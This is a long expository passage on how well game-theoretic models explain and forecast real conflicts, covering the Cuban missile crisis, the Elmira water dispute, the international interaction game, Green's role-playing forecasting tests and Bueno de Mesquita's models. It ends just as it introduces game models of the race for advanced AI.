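| Row plays top | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

Column moves from the cooperative outcome at the top left to its own best outcome at the top right, and Row can't improve on that by responding. The top right is the only nonmyopic equilibrium, no matter which outcome play starts from.

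Brams and Ismail find that Nash equilibrium does less well. Nine of the 57 games have no Nash equilibrium without randomising. In three of these, including Alternative, the only nonmyopic equilibrium is cooperative. The other six have two nonmyopic equilibria each, and the starting point determines which one the players reach.

The prisoner's dilemma has two as well. Players who start by cooperating keep cooperating, because defecting would provoke the other player into defecting too. If both are already defecting, neither moves.

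An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Brams and Ismail prove that every finite game with strict rankings has at least one Pareto-optimal nonmyopic equilibrium. They don't give a general procedure for finding one in larger games, where play can return to the initial state by many routes. Their results also don't show how often real conflicts resemble each of the 57 games, or whether real players follow the rules.

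### Stone's criticism and Brams's reply

Stone (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of Game Theory in International Relations*, calls the theory of moves "fundamentally flawed". He reanalyses several articles that use it and finds that its application to their cases is strained and that ordinary game theory can provide models that fit better.

The Cuban example supports him. At step 1 of the American sequence, the Soviets bring the missiles back because the rules end play when it returns to the initial state. But that leaves the United States at its worst outcome, which it had already bombed once to escape, and nothing in the crisis itself would have prevented a second strike.

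An ordinary tree with the same rankings doesn't need this rule. It lets the Soviets decide whether to withdraw, and then the Americans decide whether to strike:

```
Soviet Union
├── withdraw ─────────────► COMPROMISE
└── keep the missiles
    └── United States
        ├── strike ───────► AIR STRIKE, MISSILES KEPT
        └── hold back ────► BLOCKADE, MISSILES KEPT
```

If the Soviets did not withdraw, the United States would strike, because striking gives it 4 rather than 1. The Soviets therefore withdraw and get 3 rather than 1. The compromise follows without anyone having to undo an air strike, and the analysis no longer requires the doubtful comparison between bombing departing missiles and letting them stay.

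In *Response to Randall Stone*, Brams (2001) accuses Stone of serious misunderstandings and of having the wrong idea of what a scientific theory is. He also defends the theory as a way to study path dependence and to explain why players sometimes make moves that initially leave them worse off.

In his article on Cuba, Brams gives a more specific defence of leaving out the game tree, arguing that the tree kept changing as the crisis developed while the rankings stayed more or less constant. This is a fair point, since Kennedy did not know in advance who would move next. But a theory without a tree still needs rules for the order of moves and for when play stops, and the theory of moves applies the same rules to Cuba as to every other conflict, whether or not they fit.

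### The graph model for conflict resolution

Marc Kilgour, Keith Hipel and Liping Fang developed a more flexible method, the graph model for conflict resolution, from the 1980s onwards. *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kilgour and Hipel, 2005) describes its four parts: a set of decision-makers, a set of states, a map of the moves each decision-maker can make between states, and each decision-maker's ranking of the states. The analyst doesn't have to specify the order of moves, and can make a move irreversible by leaving out the reverse move.

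A state is stable for a decision-maker who would choose to stay there, and it is an equilibrium if it is stable for everyone. Definitions of stability differ in how far decision-makers look ahead and what they expect from others. An improvement in this model is a move to a state that the mover prefers. The table applies the main definitions to Alternative, treating every move as reversible, and lists the two states that are equilibria under at least one definition.

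| Definition | A player stays if ... | Compromise | Strike on departing missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | it has no improvement | no | no |
| General metarational | for every improvement, the other side has a response that leaves it no better off than staying | yes | yes |
| Symmetric metarational | the same, and it couldn't then escape to anything better than staying | yes | no |
| Sequential | the same as general metarational, but the response must benefit the responder | yes | yes |
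| Limited-move, two moves | backward induction over two moves favours staying | yes | yes |
| Limited-move, three or more moves | backward induction over that many moves favours staying | yes | no |

The Soviets could do better than the compromise by keeping the missiles after all. Under Nash stability, they keep them. Under sequential stability, they expect the Americans to respond with a strike, which would improve the outcome for the United States and give the Soviets their worst outcome, so they accept the compromise.

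After a strike on departing missiles, the United States could improve its position by returning to a blockade, but the Soviets might then bring the missiles back. If the United States looks only two moves ahead, it therefore doesn't return to the blockade. If it looks three moves ahead, it does, because it sees that the Soviets wouldn't bring the missiles back when it could respond with another strike.

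If the analyst makes the strike irreversible, the compromise is still stable under every definition except Nash. The strike on departing missiles becomes stable under all of them because the United States can no longer leave that state.

A sequel, *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), uses the proof checker Lean to verify the logical relations between the standard kinds of stability. The proof holds even when players can't compare all states or their preferences contain cycles. Ordinary backward induction can fail in either case.

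### Polluted water in Elmira

The graph model's standard example is a dispute over drinking water. In 1991, the town of Elmira, Ontario, found a carcinogen in the groundwater that was its only supply. The provincial environment ministry ordered the chemical company Uniroyal to clean it up. The ministry could modify the order. Uniroyal could delay by appealing, accept the order, or abandon its plant. The local governments could support the original order or take no position.

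After removing impossible combinations and treating every version of abandonment as one state, Kilgour and Hipel had nine states. To rank them for the ministry, they used five statements in order of importance:

1. Uniroyal does not abandon its plant.
2. Uniroyal accepts the order.
3. Uniroyal does not delay.
4. The ministry does not modify the order.
5. The local governments support the original order if and only if the ministry has not modified it.

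The program compares two states by finding the most important statement that is true of only one of them, and ranks that state higher. An expert on the dispute can check five such statements much more easily than a list of nine states, and models with more options can have thousands of states.

Three states were stable for everyone under all the main definitions. In one, Uniroyal delayed while the local governments supported the original order. In another, the ministry modified the order and Uniroyal accepted it, although the local governments supported the original. The third was abandonment, which was stable because nobody could move away from it.

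The dispute quickly reached the first of these and stayed there for several months. Then the ministry and Uniroyal announced an agreement that moved it to the second. Both preferred the second state, but neither could reach it alone. The definitions of stability cover only one decision-maker's moves at a time, so they hadn't revealed the weakness of the first state. Kilgour and Hipel explain the shift with coalition analysis, which checks whether two or more decision-makers could jointly move to an equilibrium they all prefer.

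The explanation is sensible, and a negotiator in Elmira could have used it. But Kilgour and Hipel say this dispute was an important motivation for developing coalition analysis, so the method's explanation of it isn't independent evidence that the method works. The original analysis did narrow nine states to three, two of which occurred, but it gave no way to choose between them.

The range of stability definitions also gives an analyst more freedom. Kilgour and Hipel recommend matching the definition to the decision-maker, with cautious definitions for those who know little about their opponents and limited-move stability for those who plan ahead. An analyst who chooses the definition after the event can pick one that predicts the known outcome.

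### The international interaction game

One way to restrict this freedom is to use the same game for hundreds of conflicts. In *War and Reason* (1992), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman proposed the international interaction game, a game tree that could apply to any two states in any year.

```
A
├── demand
│   └── B
│       ├── give in ──────────────► B ACQUIESCES
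│       └── counter-demand
│           └── A
│               ├── attack
│               │   └── B
│               │       ├── fight ───────► WAR STARTED BY A
│               │       └── surrender ───► B CAPITULATES
│               └── wait
│                   └── B
│                       ├── attack
│                       │   └── A
│                       │       ├── fight ──────► WAR STARTED BY B
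│                       │       └── surrender ──► A CAPITULATES
│                       └── wait ───────────► NEGOTIATION
└── no demand
    └── B
        ├── no demand ────────────► STATUS QUO
        └── demand
            └── A
                ├── give in ──────► A ACQUIESCES
                └── counter-demand ► as above, with A and B exchanged
```

The tree has eight different outcomes, which a state could rank in 40,320 ways. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman allow only rankings that meet these conditions:

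- The other side's acquiescence is the best outcome.
- The status quo and negotiation are both better than acquiescing, which is better than capitulating after an attack.
- Negotiation and the other side's capitulation are both better than any war.
- A war that the state starts is better than one that the other side starts.

Only 52 rankings satisfy all of these, which leaves 52 × 52 = 2,704 pairs.

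Fully informed states that both prefer negotiation to war will still fight if A is strong when it strikes first and helpless when B does. Suppose A ranks four of the outcomes, from best to worst, as a war that A starts, acquiescing, capitulating, and a war that B starts. B would rather fight a war started by A than acquiesce, and would rather make A capitulate than negotiate.

1. If both have made demands and A waits, B attacks, because A would surrender and B prefers that to negotiation.
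2. A therefore has to choose between starting a war and capitulating, so it attacks. B fights back.
3. B foresees this when A makes its demand, but would rather fight than give in, so it makes a counter-demand.
4. If A makes no demand at all, B will make one, and A will have to acquiesce. A prefers to start the war, so it makes its demand.

Working through the tree shows that 40 of the 2,704 pairs lead to war, always for this reason and always with A attacking first. In the earlier crisis game between fully informed players, war occurred only if the Challenger preferred it to the status quo. In this game it can occur even if both sides prefer the status quo to war, because A can't safely wait.

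The restrictions on the rankings also rule out some outcomes. A state that foresees its own capitulation does better to acquiesce earlier, so capitulation can't happen if both sides know each other's rankings. An observed capitulation therefore shows that some assumption was wrong, whereas a tree with unrestricted rankings could have fit it.

### Testing the game on two centuries of data

Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman used the same formulas to calculate utilities for every pair of states, based on military capabilities and the similarity of the states' alliances. They treated two governments with nearly the same allies, for example, as wanting similar things. They didn't read letters and memoirs to find out what each government wanted. The method is crude, but an analyst can't adjust it for one awkward case.

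They tested the game on roughly 700 European cases from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and reported that it fitted well. The version in which domestic politics determines a state's demands did better than the version in which governments choose demands based only on the international situation.

In 2000, Scott Bennett and Allan Stam extended the test to pairs of states around the world from 1816 to the 1980s. They wrote a program called EUGene that calculates the utilities and the game's solution for each pair in each year. The predictions had some relation to what states did, but the fit varied between regions. War is so rare in such data that a model that always predicted peace would be right in nearly every case. A useful test must therefore check whether conflict is more common where the game predicts it.

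Curtis Signorino had raised a more basic problem in 1999, in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*. Ordinary regressions assume that a factor such as military strength makes war steadily more likely or steadily less likely. In a game, the effect can reverse, because each side adjusts to what the other is likely to do. His alternative builds the tree into the statistics:

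1. Write each player's payoff at each ending as a weighted sum of things that can be measured, such as military strength or trade.
2. Let players make mistakes, as in quantal response equilibrium.
3. Multiply the probabilities along each path to get the chance of each ending.
4. Find the weights that make the endings in the historical record most probable.

The three-move crisis tree shows why this matters. Suppose the Challenger's utilities are 2 for a concession, 0 for the status quo and −4 for backing down, while the Defender's are 2 if the Challenger backs down, −1 for conceding and −4 for war. This table uses the quantal response formula from the experiments with λ = 1 and varies only the Challenger's utility from war.

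| Challenger's utility from war | −6 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger starts a crisis | 3% | 27% | 72% | 83% | 86% |
| Defender then resists | 91% | 50% | 20% | 9% | 6% |
| Challenger then fights | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Overall chance of war | 0.3% | 7% | 11% | 7% | 5% |

As the Challenger becomes more willing to fight, war first becomes more likely, then less likely because the Defender increasingly gives way. A regression that fits a steady trend would misdescribe this pattern. Using simulated data, Signorino found that a standard regression could produce estimates that lead to the wrong interpretation and predictions far from the true probabilities.

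When he reanalysed the international interaction game with his own method, he found at best modest support for it. This result should count for more than the favourable one in *War and Reason*, because his test uses the structure of the game being tested. But the test still assumes the game tree is correct. If governments were really playing a different game, the estimated weights would partly make up for the mistake, and nobody could detect it from the weights alone. The method also needs many cases that share the same weights, so it can't fix a forecast about one unusual crisis.

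### Rankings fitted to the result

Bossert and Sprumont's theorem shows that an analyst who may invent both the tree and the players can explain any record of outcomes. This is an extreme case of the risk in fitting a game to past events, but even with a fixed tree, an analyst can always find rankings that match a single outcome.

Several models can account for how the Cuban missile crisis ended. In the 1970s, Nigel Howard kept the rankings of Chicken but let players respond to predictions of each other's strategies, and the compromise became an equilibrium. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel modeled twelve outcomes, with players looking a short way ahead, and also found that the Soviets would withdraw. Brams changed the American ranking. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as brinkmanship, in which both sides run a risk of nuclear war as the confrontation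 continues. Because these models disagree about what the governments wanted and how they reasoned, accounting for the ending is weak support for any one of them.

In 1966, Thomas Schelling, who pioneered the study of brinkmanship, treated the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis as an American victory. Most historians now call it a compromise, partly because of the secret assurance about Turkey. An analyst who built a model in 1966 to explain a Soviet defeat would have assumed a more one-sided outcome than most historians now accept.

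The starting point also matters. Brams begins after the blockade, so he doesn't have to explain why the Soviets sent the missiles. When the rankings are known, a Challenger that prefers the status quo to withdrawing would never start a crisis in which it expects to withdraw. Khrushchev may have preferred the final bargain to the original status quo, but he more likely misjudged the American response. Brams writes that the Soviets expected the United States to accept the missiles once they were in place.

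We often can't tell what a government wanted from its behaviour. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary avoided mediation over Serbia. The political scientist Jack Levy concluded that it preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace. The historian William Jannen thought that Vienna didn't believe Russia would intervene. Both accounts fit the same decisions, but a clearer Russian threat would have prevented the war only if Jannen was right.

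Comparing similar crises can help test a reconstructed ranking. In 1908–09, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and threatened Serbia, and Russia gave way. In 1914 Russia mobilised. By then it had rearmed and had firmer support from France, and an analyst could cite these changes as reasons to rank Russia's outcomes differently in the two crises. Both changes were visible before Russia mobilised, so another retreat could have proved the analyst wrong, whereas changing the ranking just to match the outcomes explains nothing.

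Applying one rule to every player and case, even a simple rule, is a good protection against fitting the rankings to the known outcome. Readers can then dispute the rule without arguing about each outcome. The formulas in *War and Reason* are the most ambitious example. It also helps to estimate the rule on some crises and test it on others, and to report which single swaps in a ranking would change the answer, as swapping two American outcomes does in Brams's game.

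For a single crisis, the best protection against fitting the rankings to the outcome is a record made before the outcome was known. Private minutes are better than public threats, and a complete ranking with a stated prediction is better still, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. In September 1962, a US intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States discovered the missiles a month later. Because the estimate was already written down, the analysts couldn't revise the Soviet ranking and claim they had expected the missiles.

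## Tests of whether game theory predicts real decisions

The intelligence estimate of September 1962 was a single forecast. Testing how well a method predicts requires applying it to many conflicts and counting how often it is right, preferably alongside other methods that use the same information. In 2001 Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, wrote to 474 addresses of game theorists to ask for evidence that game theory predicts decisions in real conflicts. He received 18 responses, none with substantive evidence. The closest came from Brams, who thought his own predictions about Northern Ireland had mostly proved correct. Green then ran a test himself.

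### Six conflicts and three kinds of forecaster

For the test, reported by Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, he used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise:

- Artists' Protest: Dutch artists demanded financial support from their government, which gave in.
- Distribution Channel: an appliance maker proposed to sell its products through supermarkets, and the parties made a long-term commitment.
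- 55% Pay Plan: American football players and team owners disagreed about sharing revenue, and the players went on a long strike.
- Zenith Investment: the managers of a steel company had to decide how many expensive new plants to buy, and bought two.
- Panalba Drug Policy: the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a drug when its interests conflicted with those of the consumers.
- Nurses Dispute: nurses went on strike over pay and reached an agreement with management.

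Everyone received the same description of a conflict and the same list of possible decisions. The first group of forecasters, mostly students, picked the decision they thought most likely.

The second group consisted of game theorists. Green e-mailed 558 addresses, mainly belonging to Game Theory Society members, and received 99 usable forecasts from 21 people. They spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

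The third group, also mostly students, acted out the conflicts. Each person read a description of one role, such as union negotiator, before reading about the situation. The role-players then met in groups and negotiated, typically for up to an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast. The 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. "Chance" is the score that someone would expect from picking a decision at random.

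| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Distribution Channel | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Zenith Investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Panalba Drug Policy | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses Dispute | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement comes almost entirely from the Panalba case. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated the averages without it and got 28% for game theorists, 27% for unaided judgement, 28% for chance and 61% for role-playing.

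Panalba also involved less strategy than the other conflicts. The consumers took no part in the decision, so a forecaster only had to work out what a self-interested board would do, not how anyone would respond. The game theorists therefore did best on the conflict that least needed backward induction. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

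Some of the wrong forecasts were still useful. In the football dispute, 88% of the game theorists expected a strike, but they were evenly divided over whether it would be short, medium or long. Other forecasts were badly wrong. More than half of the game theorists thought the steel company would buy no new plants.

### How much game theory the game theorists used

Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. He let them answer however they liked and didn't ask them to draw a game tree or rank the outcomes.

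He asked the forecasters to describe their approach. Five economics students who had taken courses in game theory then rated these descriptions from 0 to 10, without knowing that the forecasters were game theorists. The average rating was 2.6 for evidence that the forecaster knew game theory and 2.2 for evidence that the forecaster had applied it. The descriptions were short, so they may leave out some of the forecasters' reasoning, but they contain little evidence that many forecasters solved a game.

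Forecasts rated at least 3 for applying game theory were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. With only 19 forecasts in the higher-rated group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Game theorists with more than ten years of experience were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for those with fewer than five years.

This is the main limit of the study. It provides evidence about asking a game theorist for a quick opinion, but hardly any about backward induction. The participants may not have been typical, since most people on the list didn't reply and 72 of those who refused said they were too busy. Six others refused because they thought applying game theory to these problems was inappropriate.

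### The commentaries and a second test

In one of several commentaries published with Green's article, Armstrong, whose earlier experiments supplied many of the role-playing results, argued that the design had if anything favoured the game theorists. He said this was because they had volunteered, they knew their names would appear in print, and most of the other forecasters were students with little relevant experience.

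Gary Bolton, an economist, objected that role-playing depends on game theory, because whoever sets up the exercise has to decide which players and choices matter. Hersh Shefrin, who studies the psychology of financial decisions, thought role-playing did well because role-players have the same biases as the people they represent. Both points are plausible. If Bolton is right, choosing the players and options may be the most useful part of a game theorist's work, but no forecaster in Green's study had to do it.

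Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that none of the commentators' concerns threatened his conclusion, and invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study. He also suggested that if game theory can't forecast, its other uses may be ill founded. That goes too far, because a negotiator can use a game tree to learn that the outcome depends on whether the other side prefers a strike to a small concession, even if nobody yet knows which it prefers.

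Two of the commentaries, one by Paul Goodwin and one by Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues, raised the possibility that game theorists can forecast some types of conflict better than others. Green tested this by looking for the types of conflict that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasts, such as civil unrest and disputes over shared resources. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts:

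| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Grievance: an employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Telco Takeover: one telephone company bids for another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Water Dispute: Iraq and Syria move towards war over a dam | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |

He combined these with the five earlier conflicts, leaving out Panalba. Across the eight, game theorists and unaided judgement were each right 31% of the time and role-playing 62%, compared with 28% for chance. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong had asked 77 people, mostly academics, students and managers, how accurate they expected the methods to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing.

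Role-playing beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The averages are much less certain. The game theorists' score ranged from 0 to 75% across conflicts, so another set of eight could plausibly have given them an average anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

The Water Dispute is the conflict most like the crisis game. Syria had dammed the Euphrates, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both had troops on the border. Syria released more water. Six of the eight game theorists predicted this, their best result apart from Panalba. Green found no evidence that they built formal models for any of the conflicts, so this result can't be counted as support for ranked trees. He accepts that one can therefore say game theory "has not been formally tested", and suggests a study that requires game theorists to provide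 their models.

### Role-playing as a rival method

Armstrong explains that role-playing succeeds because it represents the conflict more realistically. A student who plays a union negotiator responds to an actual offer from someone who wants something else, instead of imagining the whole exchange alone. In backward induction, the analyst also takes each side in turn, but has to imagine how the other side would respond.

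A set of role-plays can also reveal a risk. Before the International Institute of Forecasters negotiated journal royalties with the publisher John Wiley, Armstrong and a colleague compared two forecasts. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance of the contract being cancelled, and role-playing gave 42%. The negotiations ended in cancellation.

The most common role-play result was correct in seven of Green's eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three. People may not trust role-play results, though. Green reports that executives at the New Zealand company Contact Energy role-played their competitors in a new electricity market. The behaviour in the role-play was so different from what they expected that they ignored it, but a manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future".

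Knowing more about conflicts doesn't seem to make people much better at forecasting decisions in them. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, by Green and Armstrong, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither did much better than guessing. Experts who instead listed similar past conflicts and based their forecasts on how those had ended were right 45% of the time.

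Most of the evidence for role-playing comes from Green and Armstrong themselves. For six of the eight conflicts, someone compiled the list of possible decisions after the conflict ended, when it is easier to know which options matter. This affected all the methods, but a forecaster facing a live conflict wouldn't have that help.

Language models could now play the parties for much less than it costs to recruit students. A fair test would need conflicts that end after the models' training, because a model may have read about older ones and may recognize them even with the names changed. If models vary as little in role-plays as they did in the centipede game, researchers may learn little more from fifty role-plays with the same model than from one.

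### Bueno de Mesquita's first forecasting model

Bueno de Mesquita has tried for decades to forecast real decisions with formal models. His first model, which he published in 1984, treats a dispute as a choice of a point on a scale. In a dispute over a tax, for example, 0 might stand for no tax and 100 for the highest rate anyone wants. According to Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, it needs three numbers for each player, usually from experts on the dispute:

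- position, the point on the scale that the player currently argues for;
- salience, how high a priority the issue is for the player;
- potential influence, how much the player could persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could.

The model looks at the players two at a time. Player A can challenge B, which means demanding that B accept A's position, or leave B alone. If A challenges, B resists with probability S, which is B's salience. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on their relative influence and the support that each expects from others. If B doesn't resist, A wins. The expected utility of a challenge is therefore

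S × [P × u(win) + (1 − P) × u(lose)] + (1 − S) × u(win).

If A leaves B alone, the status quo continues with probability Q, which is 0.5 unless the analyst has better information. Otherwise B drifts towards the middle of the field, and this improves A's situation with probability T. The expected utility of not challenging is

Q × u(status quo) + (1 − Q) × [T × u(better) + (1 − T) × u(worse)].

A challenges B if challenging is worth more than leaving B alone. Suppose winning has utility 1 for A, losing 0, the status quo 0.5 and B's drift in A's favour 0.7, with S = 0.8, P = 0.4, Q = 0.5 and T = 1. Challenging is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52 and leaving B alone is worth 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, so A doesn't challenge. If the status quo has utility 0.3 instead, A still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving B alone is worth only 0.50, so A challenges.

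The model does four such calculations for each pair of players: two for how each player sees its own prospects, and two for how each thinks the other sees theirs. All four treat B's reply to a challenge as a lottery, whereas in backward induction B would compare the outcomes and pick the one it prefers.

### The newer model

Bueno de Mesquita's newer model gives B a choice. It uses a version of the game tree from *War and Reason*, in which players can make proposals, compromise, coerce and fight back. It adds a fourth input, resolve, on a scale from 0 for a player who would accept no compromise to 100 for one who would accept any agreement. Each player starts out believing there is a 50% chance that another player would rather coerce than compromise, and a 50% chance that it would fight back if coerced.

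One round of the model goes roughly like this:

1. Calculate each player's utilities from the distances between positions and between levels of resolve, and subtract the costs of coercing or being coerced.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability that each would prevail, using the influence and salience of all the players and how strongly they favour one side.
3. Solve the tree for every pair, once with each player moving first. With ten players, that makes 90 games.
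4. Discard proposals that are not credible. Each player moves to a weighted average of the credible proposals it has received.
5. Take a weighted average of all the credible proposals, and smooth it with the averages from the rounds before and after. This is the forecast for the round.
6. Update positions, influence, salience, resolve and beliefs, then start the next round.

The model stops when it projects that the players' total payoff would fall in the next round.

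Within a round, players reason ahead to the end of the tree, but they ignore all later rounds. Bueno de Mesquita justifies this by pointing out that nobody in a real negotiation knows how many rounds there will be, so there is no last move to start from. As a result, a player may accept a proposal that looks good now but weakens that player two rounds later. He also had to choose rules for estimating costs, updating the inputs and deciding when to stop. He acknowledges that these rules are arbitrary and that others might work as well.

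Both models need the distances between positions, so neither could run on rankings alone. The newer one averages the positions. If three equally important players hold positions 0, 10 and 100, the average is about 37. If the middle player moves to 90, the average rises to about 63, although the order of the players hasn't changed. Accurate predictions from these models would therefore be evidence for a kind of applied game theory, but not for game trees with ranked outcomes.

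### The CIA's evaluation

The best-known evidence for the first model comes from a 1995 evaluation by Stanley Feder, a political analyst at the CIA. A profile of Bueno de Mesquita republished by the Hoover Institution, where he is a senior fellow, quotes Feder saying the model was "accurate 90 percent of the time" in forecasts made before the events.

In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green pointed out that, by Feder's account, the analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied that Green had left out the more important result. Feder had compared forecasts to arrows that hit either the target or the bull's-eye. The model and the analysts both hit the target about 90% of the time, but the model hit the bull's-eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and proved right when the two disagreed.

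Because the analysts supplied the inputs, the comparison gives some evidence of what the model adds to the same information. But judging the results requires knowing what counted as the target and the bull's-eye, who decided, and how many forecasts of each kind a simple rule would have got right. Even Bueno de Mesquita writes that the meaning of the 90% is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured. Feder had also used the model in his own work at the agency, so he wasn't an outside judge.

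Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for showing how badly political experts forecast, made a similar objection. He argued that a 90% success rate is no achievement when the predictions are easy, such as predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix, and that beating individual experts isn't hard, because an average of their opinions usually beats them too.

In reply, Bueno de Mesquita listed issues on which people had used the model. Some were hard to forecast. In 1984 he predicted that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, who had chosen a different successor, and five years later they did. On other issues, such as what stand the Mexican government would take on official corruption, people could easily disagree about what would count as a correct forecast.

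He also compared the newer model with a forecast of no change. Using data from 1980 on about 100 countries, the model forecast how democratic each would be in every year up to 2008. The no-change forecast did better in the 1980s, and the model did better after 1990. Although the inputs were from 1980, he ran the test and decided to treat each round as one year after the outcomes were known. Many countries became more democratic after the Cold War, so a forecast of a general drift towards democracy would probably also have beaten the no-change forecast after 1990.

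### The European Union comparison

Research on the European Union gives a fairly clear answer to Tetlock's question about averages. Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues collected the positions of member states and EU institutions on 162 issues, with estimates of salience and influence. *The European Union Decides* (2006) compared many models on these data. Christopher Achen, one of the book's editors, found that a weighted average of the starting positions, which leaves out threats, bargaining and looking ahead, did as well as any of the complicated models, or better. The weight on each player's position is its influence multiplied by its salience.

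Bueno de Mesquita's first model did much worse on these issues than it had at the CIA. He argues that his models are for conflicts in which someone might use coercion, whereas EU governments deal with each other constantly and trade favours across issues. His 2011 article therefore also compares the models on subsets of the issues that he expected to be more competitive. The table gives the median error and then the mean error, in points on the 100-point scale, with all players given equal influence.

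| Issues | Newer model | First model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with estimates of resolve | 7.7 / 8.9 | 18.5 / 21.5 | 12.5 / 11.8 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 8.2 / 16.9 | 10.0 / 29.4 | 8.6 / 19.4 |
| 111 that were new issues, not amendments | 12.9 / 23.4 | 20.0 / 31.1 | 14.5 / 23.8 |
| All 162 | 12.7 / 22.8 | 20.5 / 30.2 | 14.4 / 22.5 |

The newer model is clearly better than the first one. Its advantage over the weighted average is small except on the nine issues in the top row. Those issues come from a separate dataset and are the only ones for which experts had estimated resolve. For the others, Bueno de Mesquita set everyone's resolve to 50.

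He did the same for the nine issues to check how much this mattered. The newer model's median error rose from 7.7 to 16.0 and its mean error from 8.9 to 22.2, both worse than the weighted average. So the success in the top row depends on the estimates of resolve. These may contain valuable information about who will give way, but nine issues are too few to be confident of that. An expert who knows the outcome could also easily misremember resolve, so it matters when the estimates were made.

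Gerald Schneider and colleagues tested a different bargaining model in 2010. Its mean error on the 162 issues was 19.5, lower than that of both the newer model and the weighted average. It also uses numerical utilities.

### What a test of ranked trees would need

There seems to be no published study that scores forecasts made only from game trees and rankings of outcomes. Green didn't require his game theorists to provide trees or rankings, Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting models use numerical inputs, and *War and Reason* calculated utilities by formula in its large historical tests. The laboratory experiments tested backward induction directly, but the experimenters supplied the trees and payoffs, which a forecaster has to work out.

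Such a study could go like this:

1. Choose unresolved conflicts by a fixed rule, for example every tenth strike threat, takeover bid and border dispute that certain newspapers report in a year.
2. Have someone outside the study describe each conflict and list the possible outcomes, with a date by which to judge the result.
3. Ask each analyst for a direct forecast before they draw anything.
4. Have the analyst draw a tree and give a probability to each plausible ranking for each player. A computer solves every combination and adds up the probabilities of the rankings that lead to each outcome.
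5. Lodge the tree, the rankings and the forecast with a third party.
6. Score everything when the conflict ends.

Researchers can make a theory look good or bad by choosing which cases to test. Erev, Roth and colleagues note that a single well-chosen example can prove that a theory is sometimes wrong. Forecasters want to know how often the theory is roughly right, which a single example can't establish.

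The direct forecast in the third step is the most important comparison because the same person makes it with the same information. If the tree does no better, drawing it did not improve the prediction. The comparison should also include role-playing, chance and a simple rule such as "the status quo continues". It should include the same trees with numerical utilities as well, to test whether the numbers improve the forecasts.

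A good way to score probabilities is to square the difference between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and add up the squares. Lower scores are better. Suppose a tree gives the status quo 70%, a concession 20% and war 10%. If the status quo survives, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If there is a concession, the score is 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14. Giving each outcome a third always scores 0.67. An analyst who is unsure about a ranking will therefore score better on average if the probabilities reflect that doubt.

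The study would have to be much larger than Green's. If a method is right about 30% of the time, testing it on 100 independent conflicts would estimate its success rate to within about nine percentage points. In some game trees, a player's choice would depend on a gamble, and rankings alone wouldn't show whether the player would take it. The analyst should then record that the method gives no answer, and the study should report how often this happens, because a method that rarely applies is of little use even if it is usually right.

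With the trees on file, researchers could also look for why each wrong forecast failed. If a government makes a move that isn't in the tree, the analyst left out an option. If the player with the last choice picks an outcome that the analyst ranked lower, the ranking was probably wrong. If the last choice fits the ranking but an earlier one doesn't, the earlier player either wanted something other than the analyst assumed or failed to foresee the last player's choice. Interviews after the conflict could help distinguish these two explanations, and only a failure of foresight would count against backward induction itself.

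## Forecasts not yet settled: game models of the race for advanced AI

Recent papers on the race for advanced AI contain forecasts of this kind. Nobody knows yet how the race will end, so we can check only whether the forecasts follow from their assumptions and whether those assumptions are reasonable.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed human thinking in nearly all of them. Much of this literature assumes that the first country to build such a system could gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.

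### The argument for striking early

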